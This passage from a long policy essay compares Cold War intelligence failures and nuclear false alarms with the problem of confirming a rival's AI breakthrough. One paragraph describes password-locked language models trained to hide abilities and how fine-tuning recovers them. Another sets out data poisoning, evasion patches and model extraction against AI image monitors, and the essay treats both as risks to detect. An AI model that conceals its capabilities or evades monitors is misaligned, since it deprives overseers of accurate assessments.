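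Three new sources settled the argument. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reports that the first successful American reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. That October a different Soviet missile exploded at the test range and killed many people, including the commander of the missile forces. Analysts gradually realized that the Soviet Union was already developing a replacement for the missile they expected it to deploy widely. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax.

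By September 1961, satellites had photographed enough of the country for the agencies to lower their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States had been ahead since 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959.

### What the Soviet bluff explains

Khrushchev's claims misled the CIA directly, and Soviet secrecy made his claims hard to check. The secrecy hid weakness, but some Americans mistook it for a sign of strength.

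Soviet deception can't explain why the American services' forecasts differed, because they had all heard Khrushchev's speeches and faced the same secrecy. In August 1960 the Air Force still forecast 700 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, while the Army and Navy forecast 200. Bird and Bird point out that each service believed the estimates would affect its share of the defence budget. The Air Force stood to gain from a high forecast because it would receive much of the money to counter a large Soviet missile force. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money and would benefit from a low forecast, so their greater accuracy doesn't prove that they were better analysts.

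Even the forecast of 200 was more than twice the real number, so the services must have shared some mistakes. One was to assume that the Soviet Union would widely deploy the SS-6, the missile it kept testing. The tests were genuine and the inference was reasonable, but Soviet leaders deployed very few because the SS-6 was hard to handle, needed enormous support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long.

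The bluff also harmed the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large nuclear arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* describes how they failed in the 1960s to foresee the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American missile deployments. Penkovsky had warned, in the same report that called the gap a hoax, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. An agency that has exposed one bluff should not assume that the rival's next claim is also false.

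### India's hidden nuclear tests

In December 1995 American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed Indian officials a photograph, and India did not go ahead with the test. But Indian engineers learned from the confrontation what the satellites could detect.

When India prepared again for nuclear tests in 1998, the engineers did much of the work at night and put heavy equipment back in its usual place before morning. Scientists visiting the site wore army uniforms. Few people knew about the plan, and Indian officials gave American diplomats no hint of it. India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May, without warning from the CIA on either date.

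Concealment only partly explained the failure. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had won power in March, had openly promised to reconsider India's nuclear policy and "induct" nuclear weapons. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that American officials had assumed the new government would behave as they themselves would. This was another case of mirror-imaging, but it caused a false negative.

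The surprise gave observers good reason to put less trust in satellite photographs that showed no test preparations. Suppose analysts had put the probability of a test at 10% and believed that satellites would detect 95% of preparations. Seeing none would have lowered the probability to about 0.6%, or to about 5% if they had thought the detection rate was only 50%.

India had to hide work at a few shafts on a site it already controlled, whereas the Soviet Union would have had to hide hundreds of launchers and the workers building them. Pokhran therefore shows that a state can hide the last steps of a project, but it is much weaker evidence that a state can hide a whole industry.

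### How to test for deception

An analyst can start by asking what the rival would want outsiders to see. Evidence that fits this deserves less weight. Analysts should also ask what their own side would want to find. An Air Force estimate of Soviet missiles, for example, affected the Air Force's budget.

Another useful test is to compare what a signal would cost an honest state and a bluffer. Flying ten bombers in a circle is much cheaper than building 60. Similarly, a bluffer could imitate the heat from a data centre by running 100 MW of electric heaters for a year, which would cost about $44 million at an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 100,000 chips that would normally produce that heat would cost $2.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. Evidence that the chips exist and are not accounted for elsewhere would therefore be much harder to fake than the heat.

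Analysts should also compare sources that are not all under the rival's control. Khrushchev controlled Soviet speeches and air shows, but he could not add missile tests to American tracking records or stop a satellite from photographing empty fields. The Indian government controlled both what its diplomats said and what satellites could photograph at Pokhran by day, so the two sources agreed even though both were misleading.

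Finally, analysts should write down what evidence would change their minds. Bird and Bird note that American agencies were trying to prove that the Soviet Union had no large missile force, and that only complete coverage of the possible sites could prove this. Partial coverage can still make a large force very unlikely. Suppose the Soviet Union had 20 launch complexes scattered at random, and satellites had clearly photographed half of the places where they could be. The chance of seeing none of them would be about one in a million. With only two complexes, it would be 25%. The Air Force could have stated in advance how much empty territory would make it lower its forecast.

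### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from collecting evidence only for the explanation they already favour. The analyst lists all plausible explanations and all important evidence, then judges how well each piece fits each explanation. The best explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. The analyst also checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or deceptive, and lists future events that would change it.

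Here is a small example for a suspected AI breakthrough:

| Evidence | Hidden breakthrough | Bluff | Ordinary commercial project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new building with large cooling units | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| A minister boasts about a decisive system | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| 100,000 chips are missing from the count | Fits | Fits poorly | Possible, if smugglers sold them |
| The laboratory refuses to let outsiders set a test | Fits | Fits | Fits |

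The building and the refused test do not help distinguish between the explanations, though an analyst who considered only a hidden breakthrough might treat both as confirmation. The missing chips matter most, so the agency should recheck the chip count before raising an alarm.

Experiments on this method have given mixed results. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in 2008 that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, but only among participants with no professional experience in analysis. In 2018 David Mandel and colleagues compared intelligence analysts who had recently trained in the method with analysts who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Making the analysts' probability estimates consistent and then averaging them reduced the error by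 61%.

The table is therefore useful mainly as a record that others can challenge. An agency that needs a probability should ask several analysts to estimate it separately, then combine their estimates.

### Deception about AI

A laboratory can understate the computing it used, but a low figure does not necessarily mean that it wants to look weak. DeepSeek's disputed training cost figure could have been meant to hide restricted chips or to boast about efficiency, so an analyst can't infer the motive from the number alone.

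Besides holding back its best model, a state can release one it has trained to perform badly. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that developers could train a language model to hide a particular ability unless the user supplied a password. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found the same year that training such a model on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back. Inspectors with access to the model could try this, but a foreign agency that had never obtained the model could not.

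Companies can exaggerate what their systems do even when no government is involved. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to live video and speech, but the company had given it still images and written prompts. A more convincing demonstration would use problems chosen by outsiders, with answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Even then, human experts might be helping out of sight, so the speed and number of the answers also matter.

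A state could build decoy data centres to exaggerate its computing capacity or to draw an attack away from a real one. Empty halls may also have an innocent explanation, as in Ulanqab. Analysts can look for chip deliveries, network connections and staff as well as cooling units.

Analysts increasingly use AI systems to search satellite images, and a rival could attack those systems. *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix* (2025), a conference paper on monitoring arms control, considers four threats. An attacker could corrupt the images used to train the system (data poisoning), change what the satellite sees so that the system misreads it (evasion), work out what data the system relies on (inference), or copy the system by studying its answers (extraction). With a copy, the attacker could practise evasion in private.

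In 2020, Ajaya Adhikari and colleagues designed patterned patches that could stop a program from detecting military aircraft in aerial images, even though the patches covered only a small part of each plane. A person might notice the patches immediately, but nobody may look at an image that the program has dismissed. An agency should therefore have people inspect a random sample of the dismissed images and compare some of them with radar or thermal images, in which a painted pattern is less likely to hide a plane.

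Inlow's argument about missile workers is the best reply to Arnold's fear that a rival would hide its progress. A project with hundreds of thousands of chips also needs suppliers, builders, electricity and staff, and hiding all of them is expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect very large sites to be hard to hide, but they add that researchers have studied deliberate concealment too little to be sure.

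This reply works better for the size of an AI project than for its results. A rival could build its data centres openly, as American companies do, and hide only what its newest model can do. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will see how fast their competitors are advancing and recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives. Counting launchers was enough to expose Khrushchev's bluff because each launcher could fire roughly one missile at a time. Even an accurate count of chips would not show what the models running on them could do.

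## How nuclear false alarms were caught, and which checks carry over

An agency that has counted a rival's chips, questioned its own sources and looked for deception still has to confirm its alarm before anyone acts on it. Officers who watched for nuclear attacks during and after the Cold War had only minutes to do the same. Their systems repeatedly raised false alarms, none of which started a war. Declassified documents show fairly precisely how the Americans worked out that no missiles were coming, but there is much less evidence about how Soviet and Russian officers did so.

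### The American confirmation procedure

By the late 1970s the United States watched for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Satellites looked for the infrared light of a burning motor, and ground radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the system for the Senate Armed Services Committee, call this combination "fundamental and critical" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Natural events in the air or on the ground can look like a missile motor to a satellite, but they rarely also look like a missile to a radar.

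Four command posts used the data: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, a centre in the Pentagon and its backup in Maryland. NORAD analysed all the data and sent its results to the other three. Those three also received some data directly from the satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with what the sensors had detected.

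When a signal was doubtful, the four posts discussed it in a telephone conference. If they could not dismiss it, they called more senior people:

| Conference | Who took part | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, and 147 about possible threats to North America |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
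| Missile Attack Conference | All senior officials, including the president | None |

Duty officers held about seven conferences a day and discussed a possible threat about twice a week. Only one of the four Threat Assessment Conferences concerned real missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the projected path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

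Odom had also joined a conference at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three radars on the West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. The radar had actually detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him as wondering how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

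The system needed these conferences because sensitive sensors produce many false alarms. Wainstein's declassified 1975 study, *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, describes a test of the DEW Line, a chain of Arctic radars built to detect bombers. In 1958 American aircraft crossed the line 73 times, and the main radars detected every crossing. But the automatic alarm on those radars went off about 9,750 times, and operators judged only 14% of the alarms genuine. That is close to the 16% in the invented example of a warning system with a 95% detection rate. A second type of radar sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators stopped trusting it.

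### Five false alarms

| Alarm | Cause | Time available | What exposed the error | Steps already taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Echoes from the moon | About 15 minutes | No predicted impact points | None in the declassified account |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data on live screens | Up to 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
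| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip | Up to 30 minutes, less for submarine missiles | Sensors detected nothing, and the command posts saw different numbers | Bomber crews started their engines, and a command aircraft took off |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected from clouds | About 25 minutes | Too few missiles, and no visual confirmation | Unclear |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A research launch that looked like a missile | Minutes | The rocket was not heading for Russia | Disputed |

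The radar station at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later it picked up echoes from the moon, which the system classified as a possible missile attack. But the system predicted no impact points, as it should have for real missiles, and Wainstein reports that NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. Engineers later filtered out such echoes.

Popular versions add two dramatic details that do not appear in the declassified study. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, repeats the claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, though he acknowledges that accounts disagree about whether the officers stayed calm. Time's *Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation from the Kennedy years, describes officers considering whether to advise Washington to retaliate. Even if the 99.9% figure is genuine, it can't have been a sound estimate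 of the probability of an attack, because a computer's stated confidence accounts only for errors its designers considered, and these designers had not thought of the moon.

### Test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained to Carter in a top-secret memo that a simulated attack, meant for testing, had reached the live warning system. Odom (1979) forwarded the memo to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers noticed that the satellites were working normally but had detected no launches. The radars had found no submarine missiles either, although NORAD's screen showed more than 200 approaching. A Threat Assessment Conference concluded within six minutes that the attack was not real.

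The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that engineers were running the simulation to test NORAD's computers when it somehow moved to the regular display. This corrects newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. A review board spent four months looking for the cause. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that the board could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

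Accounts also disagree about how far the alert went. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and nuclear bomber crews boarded their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown's memo is the better source because he wrote it for the president within two weeks, though he had a reason to be reassuring. The timing is uncertain too. According to the headline of another National Security Archive release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six.

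The most famous story about the November 1979 alarm may actually be about the alarm of 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, wrote in a memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979. But the June alarm began shortly before 2:30 a.m. in Washington, Odom followed that night's conference call, and the false numbers on the screens were full of twos.

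### The faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a chip costing less than 50 cents replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so officers there could not see what they were sending.

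Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from declassified documents. At 2:25 a.m. the screen at SAC showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. SAC's screen cleared, but then showed 2,020 missiles of another type. At 2:37 the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles. Its duty officer called a conference two minutes later, and by 2:40 NORAD had judged the information false.

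The alarm should have ended then, but at 2:49 the Pentagon officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. This automatically triggered certain precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous" and sees no good reason for the conference. SAC ended its alert at 2:58, more than half an hour after the first false display. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognized the error within two or three minutes.

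NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, the false warnings reached SAC again, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. Engineers had added software after 3 June to catch a repeat of the error, but the software failed, as the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) acknowledges.

The investigators blamed the chip, but it may not explain every false reading. On 28 May the backup centre's screen had shown 9,000 missiles for a few seconds, and on 6 June the Pentagon's showed six. Podvig points out that a chip that inserted twos would not produce either number.

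### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

On the night of 26 September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer, Soviet satellites signaled that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, found no visual confirmation of a launch. He had also learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so he judged the alarm false.

Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war by himself. Cunliffe (2022) writes that Petrov had 25 minutes and ignored an order to report any suspected attack immediately. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that Petrov did report to the higher command centre and told it that the alarm was false.

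Petrov could not have launched anything. Higher command posts would have assessed the alarm, and the General Staff would then have contacted the country's leaders. If the leaders took the alarm seriously, they could have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after a single explosion, because they might have taken it for an accident.

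Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought instead that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they believed an attack was coming and had only minutes to act. Documents can't resolve this disagreement, because the documentary record of Soviet accidents is, as Podvig describes it, "virtually nonexistent". His own account relies heavily on memoirs and interviews.

Petrov's judgement was right, but part of his reasoning was risky. He assumed that the United States would attack the way he had been trained to expect. Israeli analysts made similar assumptions about Egypt and missed its attack in 1973, as American analysts did about India before its 1998 nuclear tests. The lack of confirmation was the better reason to doubt the alarm, because it did not depend on guessing the enemy's plans.

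### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, reports that the rocket reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres. Its height and range looked to Russian radar crews like those of an American Trident submarine missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the announcement never reached the crews.

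In the standard account, Russian nuclear forces went on high alert and President Boris Yeltsin received the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear launch. Russia Matters collects accounts that disagree with this version. According to a 1997 article in the newspaper Izvestia, officers at the warning station quickly saw that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and that no unusual action was needed. The article also suggests that officials had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to show Yeltsin how important the missile-warning service was and so delay a reorganization. Another account suggests that Yeltsin mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's strength. In the same collection, the arms control expert Nikolai Sokov writes that computers did classify the rocket as a combat missile. The alarm was therefore real, but it is uncertain how close it came to a launch decision.

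### Whether the safeguards worked

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan treats the American alarms as "normal accidents", errors that a complex organization will eventually produce in ways its safeguards were not designed for. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the design of the command system was at fault. He also thinks the alarms could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

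Other investigators thought the safeguards had worked. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war, because people correctly judged the false information and took no irrevocable step. They called alerting the bomber crews prudent, since bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape. A contributor to Warrior Maven, a military news site, calls claims of a near miss "greatly exaggerated" and points out that nobody has ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

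Brown made both arguments. After the November alarm, he told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed". He later wrote that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation very serious, but he still believed that the human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action.

Sagan is right that errors come from sources nobody planned for, such as moonrise, a simulation on the live display or a chip that wrote twos. Fixing one fault did nothing to prevent the next, and the search for the cause of one alarm even produced another. The defenders are right that in each American case people identified the error before doing anything irreversible. But that was easier because the sensors clearly contradicted the screens and the United States was not in the middle of a crisis with the Soviet Union.

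Brown told Carter that the Soviet Union carried out 50 to 60 test launches a year. If these came at random times, the chance of the coincidence that Sagan feared, a test launch during a 32-minute alarm, was only about 0.3%. In a crisis the chance could be much higher, because a government that feels threatened may test or move more weapons.

### What the absence of a war can prove

Five well-known alarms passed without a nuclear war. If each had carried a 50% chance of starting one, all five would have passed safely only 3% of the time, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. With a 10% chance each, that figure rises to 59%. Five alarms are therefore too few to distinguish a 10% risk from a negligible one, and a 10% risk would be far too high. Historians also can't compare this outcome with others, because few of them might have survived if a false alarm had caused a full-scale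 nuclear war.

None of the five alarms came from a real attack, either, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right each time. We therefore can't tell from the record whether the same people would have recognized a real attack. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem when they asked whether controllers who were good at spotting erroneous data could have dealt with a real attack that began with such data.

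### How an AI alarm differs

| | Missile alarm | AI alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check | Minutes | Probably weeks or months |
| What settles the question | The missiles arrive or they do not | Nothing comparable |
| Experience with the real event | Many real launches, though no attack | No real breakthrough |
| Nothing from a second source | Almost rules out a mass attack | Often means little |
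| If the state waits | Enough weapons survive to retaliate | The rival's lead may grow |

The main advantage of an AI alarm over a nuclear one is the extra time to check it. Petrov had no time to consult outside experts, but an agency that suspects an AI breakthrough may be able to recheck the chip count, look for another source and ask outside experts to examine a claimed result.

However, a long alarm leaves more time for unrelated events that might seem to confirm it. An unrelated Soviet launch was very unlikely during the 32-minute alarm in June 1980, but analysts should expect around six unrelated releases during a six-month AI alarm, at the 2026 rate of about one notable Chinese model a month. A long alarm also gives agencies time to become committed to their conclusions, as the CIA did over the aluminium tubes.

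The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions has no equivalent in AI. If no missiles have arrived an hour after an alarm, the alarm was false, but if an expected AI breakthrough has not appeared after a year, the rival may have been delayed, may have hidden it or may never have been close.

The Soviet Union could wait because it expected part of its nuclear force to survive. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A state that waits during an AI alarm can't count on catching up with the rival's research afterwards, but it keeps its nuclear forces. If James Fearon is right that AGI would not allow a reliable disarming strike, those forces would still deter the worst uses of the rival's advantage, and the state could wait more safely than MAIM's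 supporters assume.

An AI alarm also requires more steps of inference than a missile alarm. A radar echo and the heat of a burning motor come from the missile itself, while chips and buildings are only indirect signs of a breakthrough.

### Which checks carry over

Different kinds of evidence remain the best protection against false alarms, but an agency has to choose them carefully. Satellite images and a chip count can agree and still show only the size of a project. The agency also needs evidence of what the system can do before it treats an AI alarm as confirmed.

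As with the satellite photographs of Pokhran, silence from a second source is reassuring only if that source would probably have detected a real event. For example, an alarm might have a 16% probability of being right, and the second source might never raise a false alarm. If the second source detects 99% of real events, as working satellites might for a mass missile attack, its silence lowers the probability to 0.2%. If it detects 30%, as a spy in one laboratory might, its silence lowers the probability only to about 12%.

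The practice of marking test data carries over directly. After the 1979 alarm, Brown barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning the people concerned. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, an assessment by the GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that NORAD then built a separate site for testing software. After June 1980, NORAD also changed its line-check message so it no longer looked like an attack warning. An agency that runs exercises about a Chinese breakthrough should mark every invented report in a way that survives copying and translation, and keep these reports out of any database that its analysts or AI systems search for real evidence.

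NORAD also installed a screen that showed its officers what they were sending to the other command posts. A similar check would have helped with Curveball. Analysts who write an AI assessment should likewise see the version that reaches the president, so that they can object if it leaves out their doubts.

People also need permission to disbelieve the system. Podvig thinks the officers in June 1980 gave the screen too much weight, even though the sensors showed nothing, because their procedures required them to respond to it. He suggests that adding the option "I don't trust this thing" to their checklist might have helped. At the time, SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. After June, the officer was required, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the sensors first.

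For an AI alarm, this means letting an analyst report "the evidence looks alarming, but I don't believe it" without losing a promotion. The KGB officers who worked on RYaN did not have that freedom. Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. An agency can do the same by not letting the unit that would sabotage a data centre decide whether the alarm is true.

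It is harder to doubt a warning when nobody understands how the system reached its conclusion. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI program instead of a few odd numbers. Calling NORAD would not have helped if NORAD did not know how the program worked either. An agency that uses AI to search satellite images should therefore let its officers see the images behind each alert.

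Officers can also become too ready to dismiss alarms. The operators of the DEW Line learned to ignore an alarm that was nearly always false. After June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real one. Officers should record their reasons for rejecting an alarm, so that "the last one was false" does not become the only reason.

Such records also make it possible to review errors. Before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false warnings caused by faulty equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that these happened two or three times a year. After the November alarm, Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, had complained of "complacency" about false alerts. A review can be useful even if it never finds the exact cause, as NORAD's separate test site shows, but it may still leave weaknesses unrepaired. GAO's *Tactical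 Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reports that the system still used incompatible computers five years after the chip failed.

An AI alarm would be harder to review than a nuclear one, because the agency might never learn whether it was false. When the agency raises an alarm, it should record what it expects to observe and set a date to check, perhaps six months later. Reviewers who did not work on the original assessment can then compare the forecast with what happened. They should also review the alarms the agency dismissed, since one of them may have been real.

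## Choosing a response when the alarm cannot be confirmed

An agency can run every check on an AI alarm and still put the probability of a breakthrough at 20% or 60%. Its government then has to decide how to respond while uncertain. It can settle in advance who may order a response and how probable a breakthrough must be to justify each kind of response.

### Automatic, delegated and fresh decisions

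An automatic trigger starts a planned response as soon as the evidence meets a written condition. Under delegated authority, an official whom leaders chose beforehand can order certain responses. With a fresh decision, no response starts until the leaders have considered the case themselves.

Automating the response makes the most sense if a takeoff could be very fast. If Abecassis is right that recursive self-improvement might finish in days, a cabinet that needs a week to meet and argue will decide too late. Automation may also deter a rival that would otherwise gamble on frightened leaders hesitating. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that a threat can become more credible when the person making it gives up the option of backing down.

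However, an automatic trigger also acts on false alarms. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a warning system raises a false alarm in 5% of months. If one alarm were enough to start an attack, the state would attack in 46% of years without a breakthrough. If two independent systems of this kind had to raise alarms in the same month, the figure would fall to 3% a year, but the chance of at least one mistaken attack over a decade without a breakthrough would still be 26%.

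Delegation works even when leaders are travelling, ill or quarrelling. An official who knows the sources can act within hours, or refuse to act. In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him. But delegated orders can contain mistakes that nobody notices for years. Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012 show that, until October 1968, American orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if the attack was accidental or came from only one of the two countries. President Johnson changed the orders after his advisers pointed out the danger.

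Eisenhower delegated authority in case leaders were killed or could not be reached. That reason hardly applies to an AI alarm, because leaders will probably be alive and reachable for the weeks it lasts. Delegation suits urgent steps that do little harm, such as redirecting a satellite or locking down a laboratory's computers.

Leaders who decide case by case can consider doubts that nobody thought to write into a rule. The designers of the Thule radar had not thought of the moon, and a rule for responding to cyberattacks would probably not have made an exception for an American company's runaway test. But leaders can only consider the doubts they hear about, and Golda Meir did not know that Israel's eavesdropping devices were switched off.

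The United States and China may have ruled out some kinds of automation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's claim that the two presidents agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. It is unclear whether a person who merely carries out a written rule would count as involved, or whether covert cyber sabotage would count as a major military operation.

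### How others can exploit a known trigger

A rival that knows the trigger threshold can stay just below it. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which could exchange data at 400, and later the H800, a slowed version of its best chip. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The United States restricted both chips a year after the original rule.

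Nvidia did this openly and legally, to keep its customers. A government that feared an attack would have a much stronger motive. It could build two sites of 90,000 H100-equivalents if the trigger were 100,000 at one site, or train its model to score slightly lower if the trigger were a test score.

A third party may want to trigger an attack. If an exile group knows that two particular reports would start one, it only has to forge those two. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1% chance of a real breakthrough that meets the condition and a 2% chance that somebody successfully fakes one. Two-thirds of the attacks would be responses to forgeries.

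A government could keep its exact condition for attacking secret, but then the rival might meet it unknowingly, and a leak would let the rival exploit it. A decision made only after an alarm is harder to exploit because even the leaders don't know in advance exactly what evidence will convince them. For the same reason, it leaves the rival less sure what will bring an attack.

### Responses in order of how far they can be undone

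Under the rule for acting, a response is justified when the probability of a breakthrough exceeds C / (e × L). The table applies this rule to seven responses, starting with the easiest to undo, using invented figures. L, the loss from a breakthrough that nobody stops, is 100, and e is the share of that loss the response would prevent on average, including by leading to better decisions later.

| Response | Can the state undo it? | C | e | Probability needed |
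|---|---|---|---|---|
| More collection | Yes, unless the rival catches a spy | 0.1 | 5% | 2% |
| Private questions to the rival | Mostly, but they reveal what the state suspects | 0.2 | 4% | 5% |
| Tighter security at home | Yes, though research may have slowed | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Export measures | Partly | 5 | 20% | 25% |
| Public disclosure | No, but the state can publish a correction | 4 | 10% | 40% |
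| Cyber sabotage | No, but the rival may be able to repair the damage | 21 | 30% | 70% |
| Physical attack | No | 45 | 50% | 90% |

Questioning the rival privately carries little risk, but it can help the rival hide its work. In 1995, the American ambassador showed Indian officials a satellite photograph of their nuclear test site, and they learned from it what they had to conceal. Tighter security at home is useful even if the alarm is false, because it makes the country's own models harder to steal.

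A state can lift export restrictions if the alarm proves false, but the rival may have adapted by then. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. It was responding to allegations of smuggling, not to a breakthrough alarm. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) says the restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. It also says that Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, and that Beijing has proposed export controls on some Chinese AI tools. If Washington lifted the restrictions, these companies might not go back to Nvidia. A foreign agency would also have more trouble counting chips that China made for itself. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts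 name the new restrictions among the threats to the US–China détente.

Public disclosure lets outside experts find mistakes in the evidence, and it may persuade allies to help. But it can expose a source, and leaders find it hard to withdraw a public accusation. These risks are why disclosure needs a higher probability than export measures in the table, although its direct cost is slightly lower.

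The figure of 21 for cyber sabotage depends mostly on the risk of retaliation, since it assumes about a one-in-five chance of a war as bad as the rival's victory. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. If the chance of such a war were only 5%, the figure might be about 6, and a 20% probability that the breakthrough is real would be enough to justify sabotage. Two officials who agree on how likely the breakthrough is can therefore disagree about sabotage because they expect different reactions from the rival. Hendrycks and his co-authors put covert sabotage directly above espionage on their escalation ladder, which makes sense only if the risk of war is low.

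A physical attack needs a 90% probability here because the cost of 45 includes roughly a 40% chance of such a war.

### One alarm over ten weeks

Suppose that the base rate is 1% for the whole period, and that an agency receives the following evidence about a rival laboratory:

| Week | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a breakthrough | Strongest response justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
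| 1 | Satellites show a new 100 MW data centre | 3 | 3% | More collection |
| 3 | An engineer says AI has made the laboratory's research five times as fast | 8 | 20% | Tighter security at home |
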